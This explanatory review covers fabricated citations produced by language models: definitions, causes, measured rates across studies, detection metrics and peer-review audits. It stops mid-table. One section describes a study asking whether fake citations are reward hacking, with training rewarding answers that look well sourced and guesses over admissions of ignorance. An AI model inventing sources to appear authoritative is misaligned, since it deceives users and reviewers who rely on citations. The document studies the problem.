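# How reliably expert reviewers catch fabricated citations and invented sources

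## What is a fabricated citation, and what does it mean to catch one?

A citation identifies the source of a claim so that readers can look it up and judge it. A fabricated citation refers to a paper, book, court case or report that does not exist. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, easily produce such citations, and since 2023 people have found them in published scientific papers and court briefs.

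Many of these citations take most of their material from real work. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models and found an entry for a paper on REPE, a method that helps dialogue systems understand several languages. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did introduce REPE, in *Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners*, but almost everything else in the entry is wrong.

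| | The entry in the survey | The real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Main title | REPE | Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners |
| Subtitle | Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling | Advancing Cross-Lingual SLU through Representation-Level and Prediction-Level Alignment |
| Authors | Zhang, Chen, Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang, Zou |
| Published in | EMNLP 2024, main proceedings | ACL 2024, short papers |
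| Identifier | A DOI in the right format for the venue | A different DOI |

Nobody ever published the paper that the entry describes, but its details look plausible. A reader in the field would recognise the method and the conference; EMNLP and ACL are leading conferences on language technology. The DOI, a permanent code for a publication, begins with the publisher's own prefix, and the surname Chen is on both author lists.

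### Four faults that a checker must tell apart

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist; some writers call these hallucinated, phantom or ghost citations. İlter uses "chimeric reference" for a fabricated reference whose parts look plausible individually and come partly from real publications. Some fabricated references have no parts that can be traced to real publications. İlter's audit also found a citation to a software demonstration paper by an author named "The AI Guy". Most fabricated references are less obvious, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes them as well formatted, suited to their context and very hard to tell from genuine references without looking them up.

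A citation can also go wrong when the work is real. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, illustrate this with Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A citation to "Tomas" Kuhn, 1963, contains metadata errors, but still leads the reader to the right book. A citation to the same book for the claim that ethical standards matter to scientific progress is an unsupported citation, because Kuhn made no such claim there. Their example of a fabricated citation is *The Ethics of Science and Technology in the 20th Century*, attributed to Kuhn and dated 1998, two years after he died.

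Distinguishing fabricated references from lesser citation faults matters for assigning blame. Resnik and Hosseini argue that a fabricated reference can amount to research misconduct under US federal rules if the citations serve as data, as in a review article, and the researcher never checked what the model produced. They regard metadata errors and unsupported citations as poor scholarship. The distinction also matters for counting, because the lesser faults are much more common. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), a test of chatbots on medical questions, 232 of 7,676 citations had metadata errors and 23 led to no real publication. Resnik and Hosseini also cite a meta-analysis in which almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate, about half of them seriously.

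Telling a metadata error from a chimera takes judgement. One entry in İlter's audit gave the correct identifier for a paper on a method called Self-Refine, but invented the author list and added "with GPT-4" to the title. İlter counted it as fabricated. Another entry changed the title of a well-known paper and its first author's given name, and İlter counted that one as a metadata error. Other researchers use different rules. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked the model GPT-4.1 for 100 references and accepted an entry as real if its title matched a real paper, even when some of the authors were false. Under that rule, 17 were fabricated, 68 were partly wrong and 15 were correct. A stricter rule about authors would count some of the 68 as fabricated, so a fabrication rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used.

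Failing to find a work also doesn't prove that it was invented. İlter located 19 real works that were missing from the indexes the audit software searched. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing education literature, found that many suspicious entries came from faulty publisher records or ordinary human error. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) therefore uses a separate label, "unresolved", for references that nobody could confirm or rule out.

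Phantom references are older than language models. The publisher Elsevier once made up an article, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and others, to show authors how to format a reference. As Retraction Watch reported in *The "phantom reference"* (2017), almost 400 papers went on to cite it. Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of management who traced the citations, found that nearly 90% were in conference proceedings, though about 40 papers in established journals also cited it. Harzing suspected that authors had written over Elsevier's template and left the example in. Anyone who knew about this reference could search for it, whereas a language model can invent a new one for every request.

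### Why language models invent references

A language model is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. When a user later asks for references, the model can write a plausible string of names, words and numbers without looking anything up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why some parts of such a string are correct and others are not. A model can learn spelling and punctuation from enough text because they follow patterns, but it can't work out a pet's birthday from other data because the date is arbitrary. The format of a reference is regular, but who wrote a given paper and which pages it appeared on are largely arbitrary.

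Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, turn this into a lower bound on errors. Suppose someone mixes valid statements and random plausible falsehoods half and half, and sorts them by the probability that the model assigns to each. The sorting will go wrong some of the time, and

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

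Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. δ is usually small after the first stage of training, and |V|/|E| should be tiny for references, since anyone can write countless plausible entries for papers that do not exist. So a model whose probabilities barely separate real references from false ones will write many false ones. The bound is simpler for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of them occur exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% wrong.

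How often a paper appears in the training text therefore strongly affects whether a model cites it correctly. Niimi found that GPT-4.1's accuracy rose with the number of citations a paper had, and that above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced entries almost word for word. For more obscure papers, a model can fill gaps with details from related ones. When Niimi asked for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, one entry combined authors, part of a title and a journal name from different real studies. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models respond to rare concepts in much the same way as to nonexistent ones.

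Authors' names are the part of a reference that models most often get wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine mostly mid-sized models write 108,000 references from memory. When asked for fifteen references at a time, no model got the authors right in more than 14% of them, while the best got 40% of titles right. The same problem appears in print. All 17 fabricated references in *Testing Our Foundations* had at least some invented authors.

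A model could answer that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this, because most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance. In an example OpenAI gives from a test of factual questions, its model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. They answered 24% and 22% correctly, so a ranking based only on correct answers would put o4-mini first. Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its model Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. Invented references may therefore also occur when the default is wrongly inhibited.

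### What changes when the model can search

A model with web search can find the real record and copy it, which removes the main cause of invented references. But the model still writes the reference itself, and *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that it may corrupt the details while processing the search results. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right but only 50.9% of entries entirely right. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the models still rely on memory, although search engines' delay in indexing new papers may explain part of the gap. Some errors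 affected a single field, while in others the author, title and venue were wrong together, as if the model had substituted another paper.

Search also brings in web links, which can be dead because a real page has since been taken down. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, call a dead link stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has a copy of the page, and hallucinated if it doesn't. By this test, 3 to 13% of the links probably never existed, depending on the model, though the archive will have missed some real pages.

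The larger change is that a real source may still not support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested models that search the web and write reports with citations. For the leading commercial models of early 2026, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77% of the time. Another language model judged whether the page supported the claim, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of these judgements. It counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. Even so, a reader who only clicks on the links would greatly overestimate how often the sources support the claims.

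### What reviewers can ask, and who expects them to

A reviewer can check whether a source exists, whether it is the work that the reference describes, and whether it supports the claim. A quick search usually settles whether it exists. To confirm that it is the work described, the reviewer compares the authors, title and venue with the real record. This comparison exposes the REPE entry. A hurried reader would search for the method's name, find a real paper and stop there. To check whether the source supports the claim, the reviewer has to read it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) treats this last check as a comparison between the citing sentence and a specific passage of the cited work.

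Journals and conferences rarely expect peer reviewers to check that cited sources exist. They ask reviewers whether the methods are sound, the results are new and the authors know the relevant literature. A reviewer who knows a cited paper well may object that it does not support the claim, but reviewers mostly assume that cited papers exist. Resnik and Hosseini say the researcher who used an AI model is responsible for checking.

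Courts are stricter, at least in principle. They expect the lawyer who files a brief to have confirmed that each cited case exists and supports the point it is cited for, and judges have fined lawyers who did not. Opposing lawyers also have a strong incentive to look up the cases.

A grading panel, which scores AI-written work in an evaluation, checks what its instructions mention. If those cover clarity, depth and correctness, a grader may well test a doubtful claim against a source, but nobody has been told to confirm that all the sources exist. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that the sources are real. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, the research agent with the highest share of hallucinated links, 13.3%, also had a top quality score on the benchmark that supplied the questions.

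### Measuring detection

The counts from the automated first pass of İlter's audit show how to judge the result when a reviewer or software flags some references as fabricated.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Not fabricated | 44 | 8,955 | 8,999 |
| Total | 49 | 8,963 | 9,012 |

The catch rate is the share of fabricated references that the checker flags (5 of 13, or 38%). The false alarm rate is the share of genuine references that the checker flags (44 of 8,999, or 0.5%). Precision is the share of flagged references that are fabricated (5 of 49, or 10%). About nine in ten flags are therefore wrong, even though the checker flags very few of the genuine references.

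Precision depends heavily on the share of references that are fabricated. A reviewer might have a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. If finished human work has the 0.14% fabrication rate that İlter reports, 10,000 references would include 14 fabricated ones. The reviewer would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag about 100 other references, for a precision of 11%. If 10,000 references instead came straight from a model and one in five were fabricated, as in a test of GPT-4o on mental health topics that Resnik and Hosseini describe, the same reviewer would catch 1,800 and wrongly flag 80, for a precision of 96%.

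The catch rate is the hardest of these measures to obtain because it requires knowing how many fabricated references were there at the start. *Testing Our Foundations* examined only published papers, so its 17 fabricated references are the ones that got through. Those papers would look the same whether authors had submitted exactly 17 and the reviewers caught none, or had submitted 170 and the reviewers and editors stopped 90% of them. İlter's 38% has a milder form of this problem. İlter reviewed only the 326 entries that the software had failed to settle. If any of the 8,645 entries it had confirmed were fabricated, they are missing from the 13, and the true catch rate is lower. Researchers can avoid this problem by placing a known number of fabricated references, called seeded references, in a document before the review and counting how many the reviewers flag.

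## How often do language models invent references?

Published fabrication rates for language models range from zero to 98% of references, and much of this variation comes from differences in the task. Large models that write references from memory have usually invented between a tenth and a half of them, and small models have often invented more. Chat tools that search the web have mostly invented fewer than 10% of their references in recent tests. Models that choose references from records supplied with the request invent almost none.

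Later studies took much of their method from *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). Walters and Wilder had two early ChatGPT models write short papers on 42 topics and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Both models are long out of date, but the definition of a fabricated reference is less dated. Walters and Wilder counted a reference as real if its title and authors roughly matched an actual work, even if other details were wrong.

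### Tests that ask a model for references

The largest recent test covers computer science. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields. Their software searched bibliographic databases and the web for each title, and called a reference invalid if it found no title at least 90% similar. About half of the 331,809 references failed. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate of invalid references, 14.23%, and Tencent's Hunyuan the highest, 94.93%. The rate was 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.92% for GPT-5. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and confirmed 392. But the software compared only titles, so it would have passed a reference that joined a real title to invented authors.

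*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* covers ten models, mostly cheaper ones, and four academic fields. Of the 69,557 references the models wrote, 42% counted as fabricated, with rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures use a strict definition of fabrication, and a looser one cuts them by more than half, as shown below.

Someone writing a paper is more likely to need a source for a particular sentence than a list of references on a topic. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could supply such a source. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in any of four indexes. Only 14.9% of responses named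 a real paper with a working identifier and the right journal, year and authors. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself fabricated, which may have made it harder to find a real paper that fitted.

The most thorough manual check comes from a much smaller study, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026). The study asked three models for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. The references had to be from 2020 or later, and the models had search switched off and were told not to fabricate. Two specialists who did not know which model had written which reference looked up all 300. They found that 28.3% were fabricated and that 55.0%, including the fabricated ones, had some inaccuracy. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3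 27% and Grok-4 50%.

### The request itself

All these researchers asked for references, and models seem to produce full reference lists only when asked. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also put the same topical questions to the ten models without mentioning sources, and the 3,030 answers contained no formal references. The detection software required at least two signs of a reference, such as an author with a year and the name of a journal, so it would have missed a passing "Smith (2019) found".

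In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Both kinds received the same 900 questions with and without a request for citations. The request raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the base models. A request for a longer answer had a weaker effect, so length alone does not explain the rise. Naboulsi suspects that training rewards answers for looking well sourced, but concedes that simply following instructions could produce the same pattern.

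Asking a chatbot for its sources after it has answered is even riskier, because it may not have used any. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) put 20 patient questions about rosacea, a skin disease, to three chatbots without search, then asked each for full citations of the external references it had used. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied references every time. Depending on the question, 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT's references and 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek's were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 answers.

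Refusals complicate comparisons between models. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated 13.0%. A user who wants as few fakes as possible might prefer the model that often declines, but the 21.3% rate is the relevant one for someone grading the references it wrote.

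### Newer models

Newer models fabricate references less often on average. In the Topaz test, the five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of references, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models. But a new version doesn't always improve on the last. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for its successor GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Model size seems to be a better guide than release date. Llama 4 Maverick fabricated 33.5% of references and the smaller Llama 4 Scout 49.4%, and Topaz and colleagues found that each developer's smallest model named the fewest verifiable papers.

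The newest model in any of these tests dates from May 2026, and no published study appears to have measured how often later models invent references to scholarly papers. The closest evidence comes from *NitiBench+* (2026), which tests models on questions about Thai law and checks whether each statute section they cite from memory exists. Claude Fable 5.2 invented 1 of 4,940 citations, Gemini 4 Argon invented 1 of 3,692, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2%. Small models still did badly. The 33 models together invented 19,815 citations, of which 16,209 named a law that is not in the statute book, and two small Nemotron models produced most of those.

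These results make it plausible that the strongest current models also invent far fewer papers than their predecessors. But statutes are an easier case than papers, because a country has a limited number of laws, each with numbered sections. A model that remembers a law's name and rough length can guess a section number that often exists. It can't guess a paper's authors and title that way, so inferring a 0.2% fabrication rate for scholarly references from this test would be a large extrapolation.

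### What search changes

Access to real records can matter more than the choice of model. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models each had to pick about ten references from records supplied in the prompt. At most 1.2% of any model's references fell outside those records, and none of GPT-5's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. When Xu and colleagues made open requests to the same two models, 51% and 59% of the references, respectively, were invalid.

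A model with a search tool can find such records itself, but only if it uses the tool. *NitiBench+* attributes the differences in invented citations between models with a search tool to whether they searched. This may help explain why, in *GHOSTCITE*, switching on web search together with step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect across the 13 models. Xu and colleagues concluded that the problem is the models' knowledge of the literature, but the comparison with supplied records suggests that good retrieval can make up for most of it.

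Tests of ordinary chat products show lower rates. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions. Five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 every question and requested references. ChatGPT-5 could search the web, but nobody recorded whether it did. Of the 2,736 references, 7.13% were fabricated, about 44% cited real works but contained errors, and 49.34% were correct in every detail.

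Tools built around search do better still, at least in medicine. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), reviewers verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians that answers from the medical literature. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) also found no fabricated references from OpenEvidence, and 3% from the search product Perplexity. The other rates were 27% for Claude, 42% for Copilot, 63% for Gemini and 70% for ChatGPT. The article came out in October 2026, but the librarians who ran the test collected their data in August and September 2024, mostly with free versions, so its figures for general chatbots describe products that no longer exist.

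Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the web links given by deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, probably never existed, compared with 4.8% for models that did a simpler search. The two agents they tested differed widely. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 13.3% and averaged 113 links per report, or about 15 invented links in each. OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5% and averaged 41 links, or one or two invented links per report. The combined figure is closer to Google's rate because its agent supplied nearly three quarters of the links. These figures count only invented links, so they leave out fabricated references that have no link or that link to an unrelated page.

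### Why the figures disagree

GPT-5 invented about half of its references in one test and ChatGPT-5 about 7% in another. Search accounts for some of this difference. The rest comes from how researchers define a fabricated reference, where they look for it, and what they ask the model to write.

One list from Seifi and Seyfi shows how much the definition matters. They asked GPT-5.3 for ten references on a kind of brain haemorrhage and its complications. Their specialists then scored each reference from 0 (accurate) to 3 (fabricated). The published rates and quartiles imply that one reference was accurate, five had minor errors (such as a typo or wrong page), one had a major error (such as a wrong author or journal), and three did not exist.

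| Rule for counting a reference as a failure | Failures in the list of ten | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | 3 | 30% |
| The work does not exist, or the entry has a major error | 4 | 40% |
| The entry has any error | 9 | 90% |

Seifi and Seyfi call the last of these the "hallucination rate", and by that measure GPT-5.3 hallucinated 90% of the list. Under the first rule, which is similar to the one Walters and Wilder used, the rate is 30%.

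Automatic matching has a similar problem. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* used software to score each reference out of 100 for how closely its title, authors and year matched a real record. With a cutoff of 80, 42% of references counted as fabricated, but lowering the cutoff to 65 reduced this to 17%. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 56.8% to 22.8%, and Kimi K2.5 went from sixth place to last. A model with web search separately checked 75 references that scored between the two cutoffs and found that 71 were real, so the lower figures are much closer to the share of cited works that do not exist. The rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped from 28.9% to 14.0%, which is almost the same as its rate in *GHOSTCITE*, although the fields and prompts differed.

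The fabrication rate also depends on whether vague or repeated references are counted. In the hypospadias study, Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 references, but 34 of them were general mentions of guidelines, too vague to look up. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39 references (33%), or 13 of 19 (68%) if its 20 vague mentions are excluded. Ettien and colleagues found that counting each distinct reference only once raised ChatGPT's rate from 70% to 81%, because real papers often recurred across answers and invented ones rarely did.

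Gaps in databases inflate measured fabrication rates. Bernstein and colleagues counted works missing from PubMed, the main index of medical research, as fabricated, so some of their 7.13% may be real books, reports or papers in journals that PubMed does not cover. Topaz and colleagues searched more widely and found 548 real works from outside biomedicine through the OpenAlex index. If they had relied on PubMed alone, their fabrication rate could have been about two percentage points higher. An error of that size would be a much larger share of a 7% rate than of a 55% rate.

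### Obscure topics, recent papers and long lists

Models invent more references on topics where their training data covers less of the literature. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders. It fabricated 6% of references on major depression, the most heavily studied of the three, against 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. A narrower question sometimes raised the rate. For binge eating disorder, 17% of references were fabricated in the general review and 46% in the review of digital treatments. For body dysmorphic disorder, the narrower review had the lower rate, 24% against 32%. Each of these last four percentages comes from a single review, so the contrast between disorders deserves more weight than the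 one between broad and narrow questions.

Larger tests also found that the rate varies by field. In *GHOSTCITE*, the average share of invalid references ranged from 28.8% in computation and language, the field that studies language models, to 80.2% in digital libraries. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model overall, had a rate of 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in a category for miscellaneous topics. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports rates of 26.6% for language technology and AI, and 50.1% for structural engineering, whose journals are more often behind paywalls.

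Language models are especially unreliable when citing recent papers. Xu and colleagues found that 27.61% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Most of the models had finished training before many 2025 papers appeared, so they could hardly have known about them. Part of the gap may also arise because a model that invents a reference can give it any year and may favour recent ones. Changing only the request is a cleaner test. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, all ten models did worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones, with a combined rate of 74.1% against 55.0%. Those two rates are hard to reconcile with the study's overall rate of 42%, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

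Asking for more references may also lead to more fabrication, probably most when few papers exist on the topic. If someone asks for 20 papers on a subject with only 12, the model has to return fewer, stray from the subject or invent some. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026), a study in cardiology, found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, or 17%, all of them after the eleventh entry. Nine of the ten were on one emerging topic, which also had the longest list, so the effects of length and topic are hard to separate. Xu and colleagues saw no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references, but their requests covered whole fields of computer science, which contain far more than 30 papers.

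### How many fakes to expect in one document

A grader usually sees one answer at a time and needs to turn these rates into a number of references. The expected number of fakes is the number of references multiplied by the fabrication rate. If each reference were fabricated independently with probability *p*, the chance that a list of *n* references contains no fakes would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a list of 20:

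| Fabrication rate per reference | Source of the rate | Expected fakes in 20 | Chance of no fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | İlter's audit of published surveys | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | Close to the 4.8% of links in Rao and colleagues' simpler search systems | 1 | 36% |
| 7.1% | ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedics, search available | 1.4 | 23% |
| 28% | Three models on neurocritical care, search off | 5.6 | 0.1% |

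The expected numbers hold on average whether or not fakes are independent, but the chances in the last column are correct only if they are, and real fakes cluster. GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% of its references in the neurocritical care study. If those fakes were independent, a list of ten references would have a 4% chance of containing none, yet two of its ten lists had none and another had seven. Grok-4 varied more, fabricating no references on one topic and nine out of ten on two others. In the study by Linardon and colleagues, reviews from a single model ranged from 1 fabricated reference in 35 to 11 in 24.

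A grader should therefore expect many clean lists and some very bad ones. In the orthopaedic study, the median answer had eight references and no fakes, while the worst had seven fakes. Finding one fake is a strong reason to look for others, because the eight GPT-5.3 lists that contained any had 3.4 on average. Smaller errors are much more evenly spread. Only 8% of the ChatGPT-5 answers had every reference fully correct. At that study's rates, an answer with 20 references would contain one or two fakes and about nine real works with a mistake in the entry.

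## How many invented references get through peer review?

Most invented references probably get through peer review. In the closest thing to a direct test, about 85% of the fabricated references in a set of biology preprints remained in the published papers. Nobody recorded what the reviewers noticed, so we can't tell how many of the fakes they caught. In audits of published papers, the estimated share containing invented references in 2025 ranged from 0.2% to about 5%, depending on the field, the definition and the method.

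### From preprint to published paper

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online, usually before a journal has accepted it. Comparing a preprint with its published version shows what changed before publication. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison as part of an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

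Their software looked up each cited title in two large indexes, set aside entries that were not academic works, tried again with cleaned-up titles and finally searched Google Scholar. Some real references fail this search because the software misreads the title or no index lists the work, so the researchers didn't label individual unmatched references as fabricated. Instead, they used the share of references that went unmatched up to late 2022, which was stable, as a baseline and attributed any later rise to language models. For example, if 1% of references had gone unmatched every month before 2023 and 1.4% did in August 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of that month's references were fabricated.

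Zhao and colleagues' method guards against the false alarms that can ruin an audit. For example, İlter first reported that 17% of the references in the 50 surveys led nowhere, but found after a re-check that only 0.14% were fabricated. However, anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would look like fabrication under Zhao and colleagues' method. But the estimated fabrication rate was higher in the arXiv subfields where more abstracts showed signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), as one would expect if AI models were the main cause. The method also misses some fakes because it compares only titles.

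By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were fabricated, along with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues project 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections for the year. These rates are far lower than those for raw model output, presumably because authors find many of their references without a model and discard some of the invented ones.

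Peer review makes no obvious difference to these rates. The journal articles in PubMed Central had a slightly higher rate than the bioRxiv preprints, although the two collections cover different fields. Among journals, rates were highest in the bottom tenth by impact and lowest in the top tenth, but in between they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly by tracing 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

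It would be easy to read 14.7% as the reviewers' catch rate, but very different catch rates could produce it. Suppose that authors submit 100 preprints with one fake each, and that journals publish every paper they don't reject because of its fake. Here are two invented scenarios:

| | Reviewers notice nothing | Reviewers notice 40 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Papers rejected because of the fake | 0 | 30 |
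| Fakes removed before publication | 15, by authors on their own | 10, after a reviewer's comment |
| Papers published with the fake | 85 | 60 |
| Share of fakes removed, among published papers | 15% | 14% |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 0% | 40% |

We can't distinguish between these scenarios by tracing published papers, because the comparison leaves out papers that journals rejected for their references. References can also be removed without a reviewer's involvement, since authors cut passages and fix their own mistakes, and copy editors ask about entries they can't find. Some authors post a preprint only after a first round of review, when they may already have removed any fake that a reviewer spotted.

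Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past arXiv's moderators, who decide whether a submission can appear there. This is a weaker test of expert reviewers, since moderators don't do peer review and nobody asks them to check reference lists. The estimate comes from comparing accepted manuscripts with 30,981 rejected ones. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. If the 78.8% estimate applies to the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references but 21% of the fabricated ones. Moderators could have produced this result by rejecting weak manuscripts, even if they didn't notice any of the false references.

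### How many published papers are affected

The largest audit to count individual fakes appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. Maxim Topaz and others at Columbia University checked biomedical papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references they could verify. The share of papers containing a fake rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

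The Columbia team found 4,046 fakes in just over three years, far fewer than the 8,140 that Zhao and colleagues estimate PubMed Central gained in August 2025 alone. Much of the gap probably comes from how the Columbia software worked. It used a reference's identifier to fetch a record, then compared that record with the reference. About 29 million of the collection's 126 million references went unverified, and many fakes may be among them, because an invented paper often has no identifier. Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some real but hard-to-find works as fabricated.

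The Columbia team's estimate of the growth in fabricated references is more reliable than its estimate of their level, because the team used the same method throughout. The number rose from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The timing is consistent with the spread of language models, which became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, so papers written with their help would have started to reach the archive in 2024. But the team says that changes in which journals the archive indexes and more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) may also have contributed. The team found 15 fabricated references in 11 papers that the same two core co-authors had published in one surgical journal.

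Review articles contained 16.7 fake references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Review articles usually have longer reference lists, and so more chances for a fake, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean their authors are more careless.

Computer science conferences have higher rates. Xu and colleagues ran their software, CiteVerifier, on 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight conferences and other venues in AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references. Sixteen people checked the flags by hand over about a month and confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 papers, or 1.07% of papers. The rate was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Many of the earlier papers predate ChatGPT, so ordinary mistakes probably account for much of the 0.89%, and the rise of 0.7 percentage points is a better guide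 to what language models added.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. The researchers used software to find references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in the field but matched no known title, then searched for these works by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if they found no such paper, or if they found a similar one but the reference got at least two important details wrong, such as the authors and the page numbers. The number of papers with fabricated references rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%).

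More than half of the 2025 papers came from the EMNLP conference, where 154 papers (3.7%) contained a fake reference. Of those, 105 were in the main conference or in Findings, a companion collection for papers that reviewers also judged sound, so the problem wasn't confined to workshops, which often review papers less strictly. Sakai and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, and it leaves out invented journal articles and books whose entries mentioned neither arXiv nor a conference in the field.

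Fabricated references are also increasing in smaller fields, from a lower starting point. *Testing Our Foundations* reports 30 fabricated references in 14 computing education papers, all of them recent. The field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, had 3 in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report the highest rate in *Phantom References*. They checked papers accepted at the AI conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and at the computer security conference USENIX Security. In 2025, roughly one paper in twenty at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably fabricated. Some award-winning papers also contained fabricated references.

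| Audit | Papers | Affected in 2025 | What counts as a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
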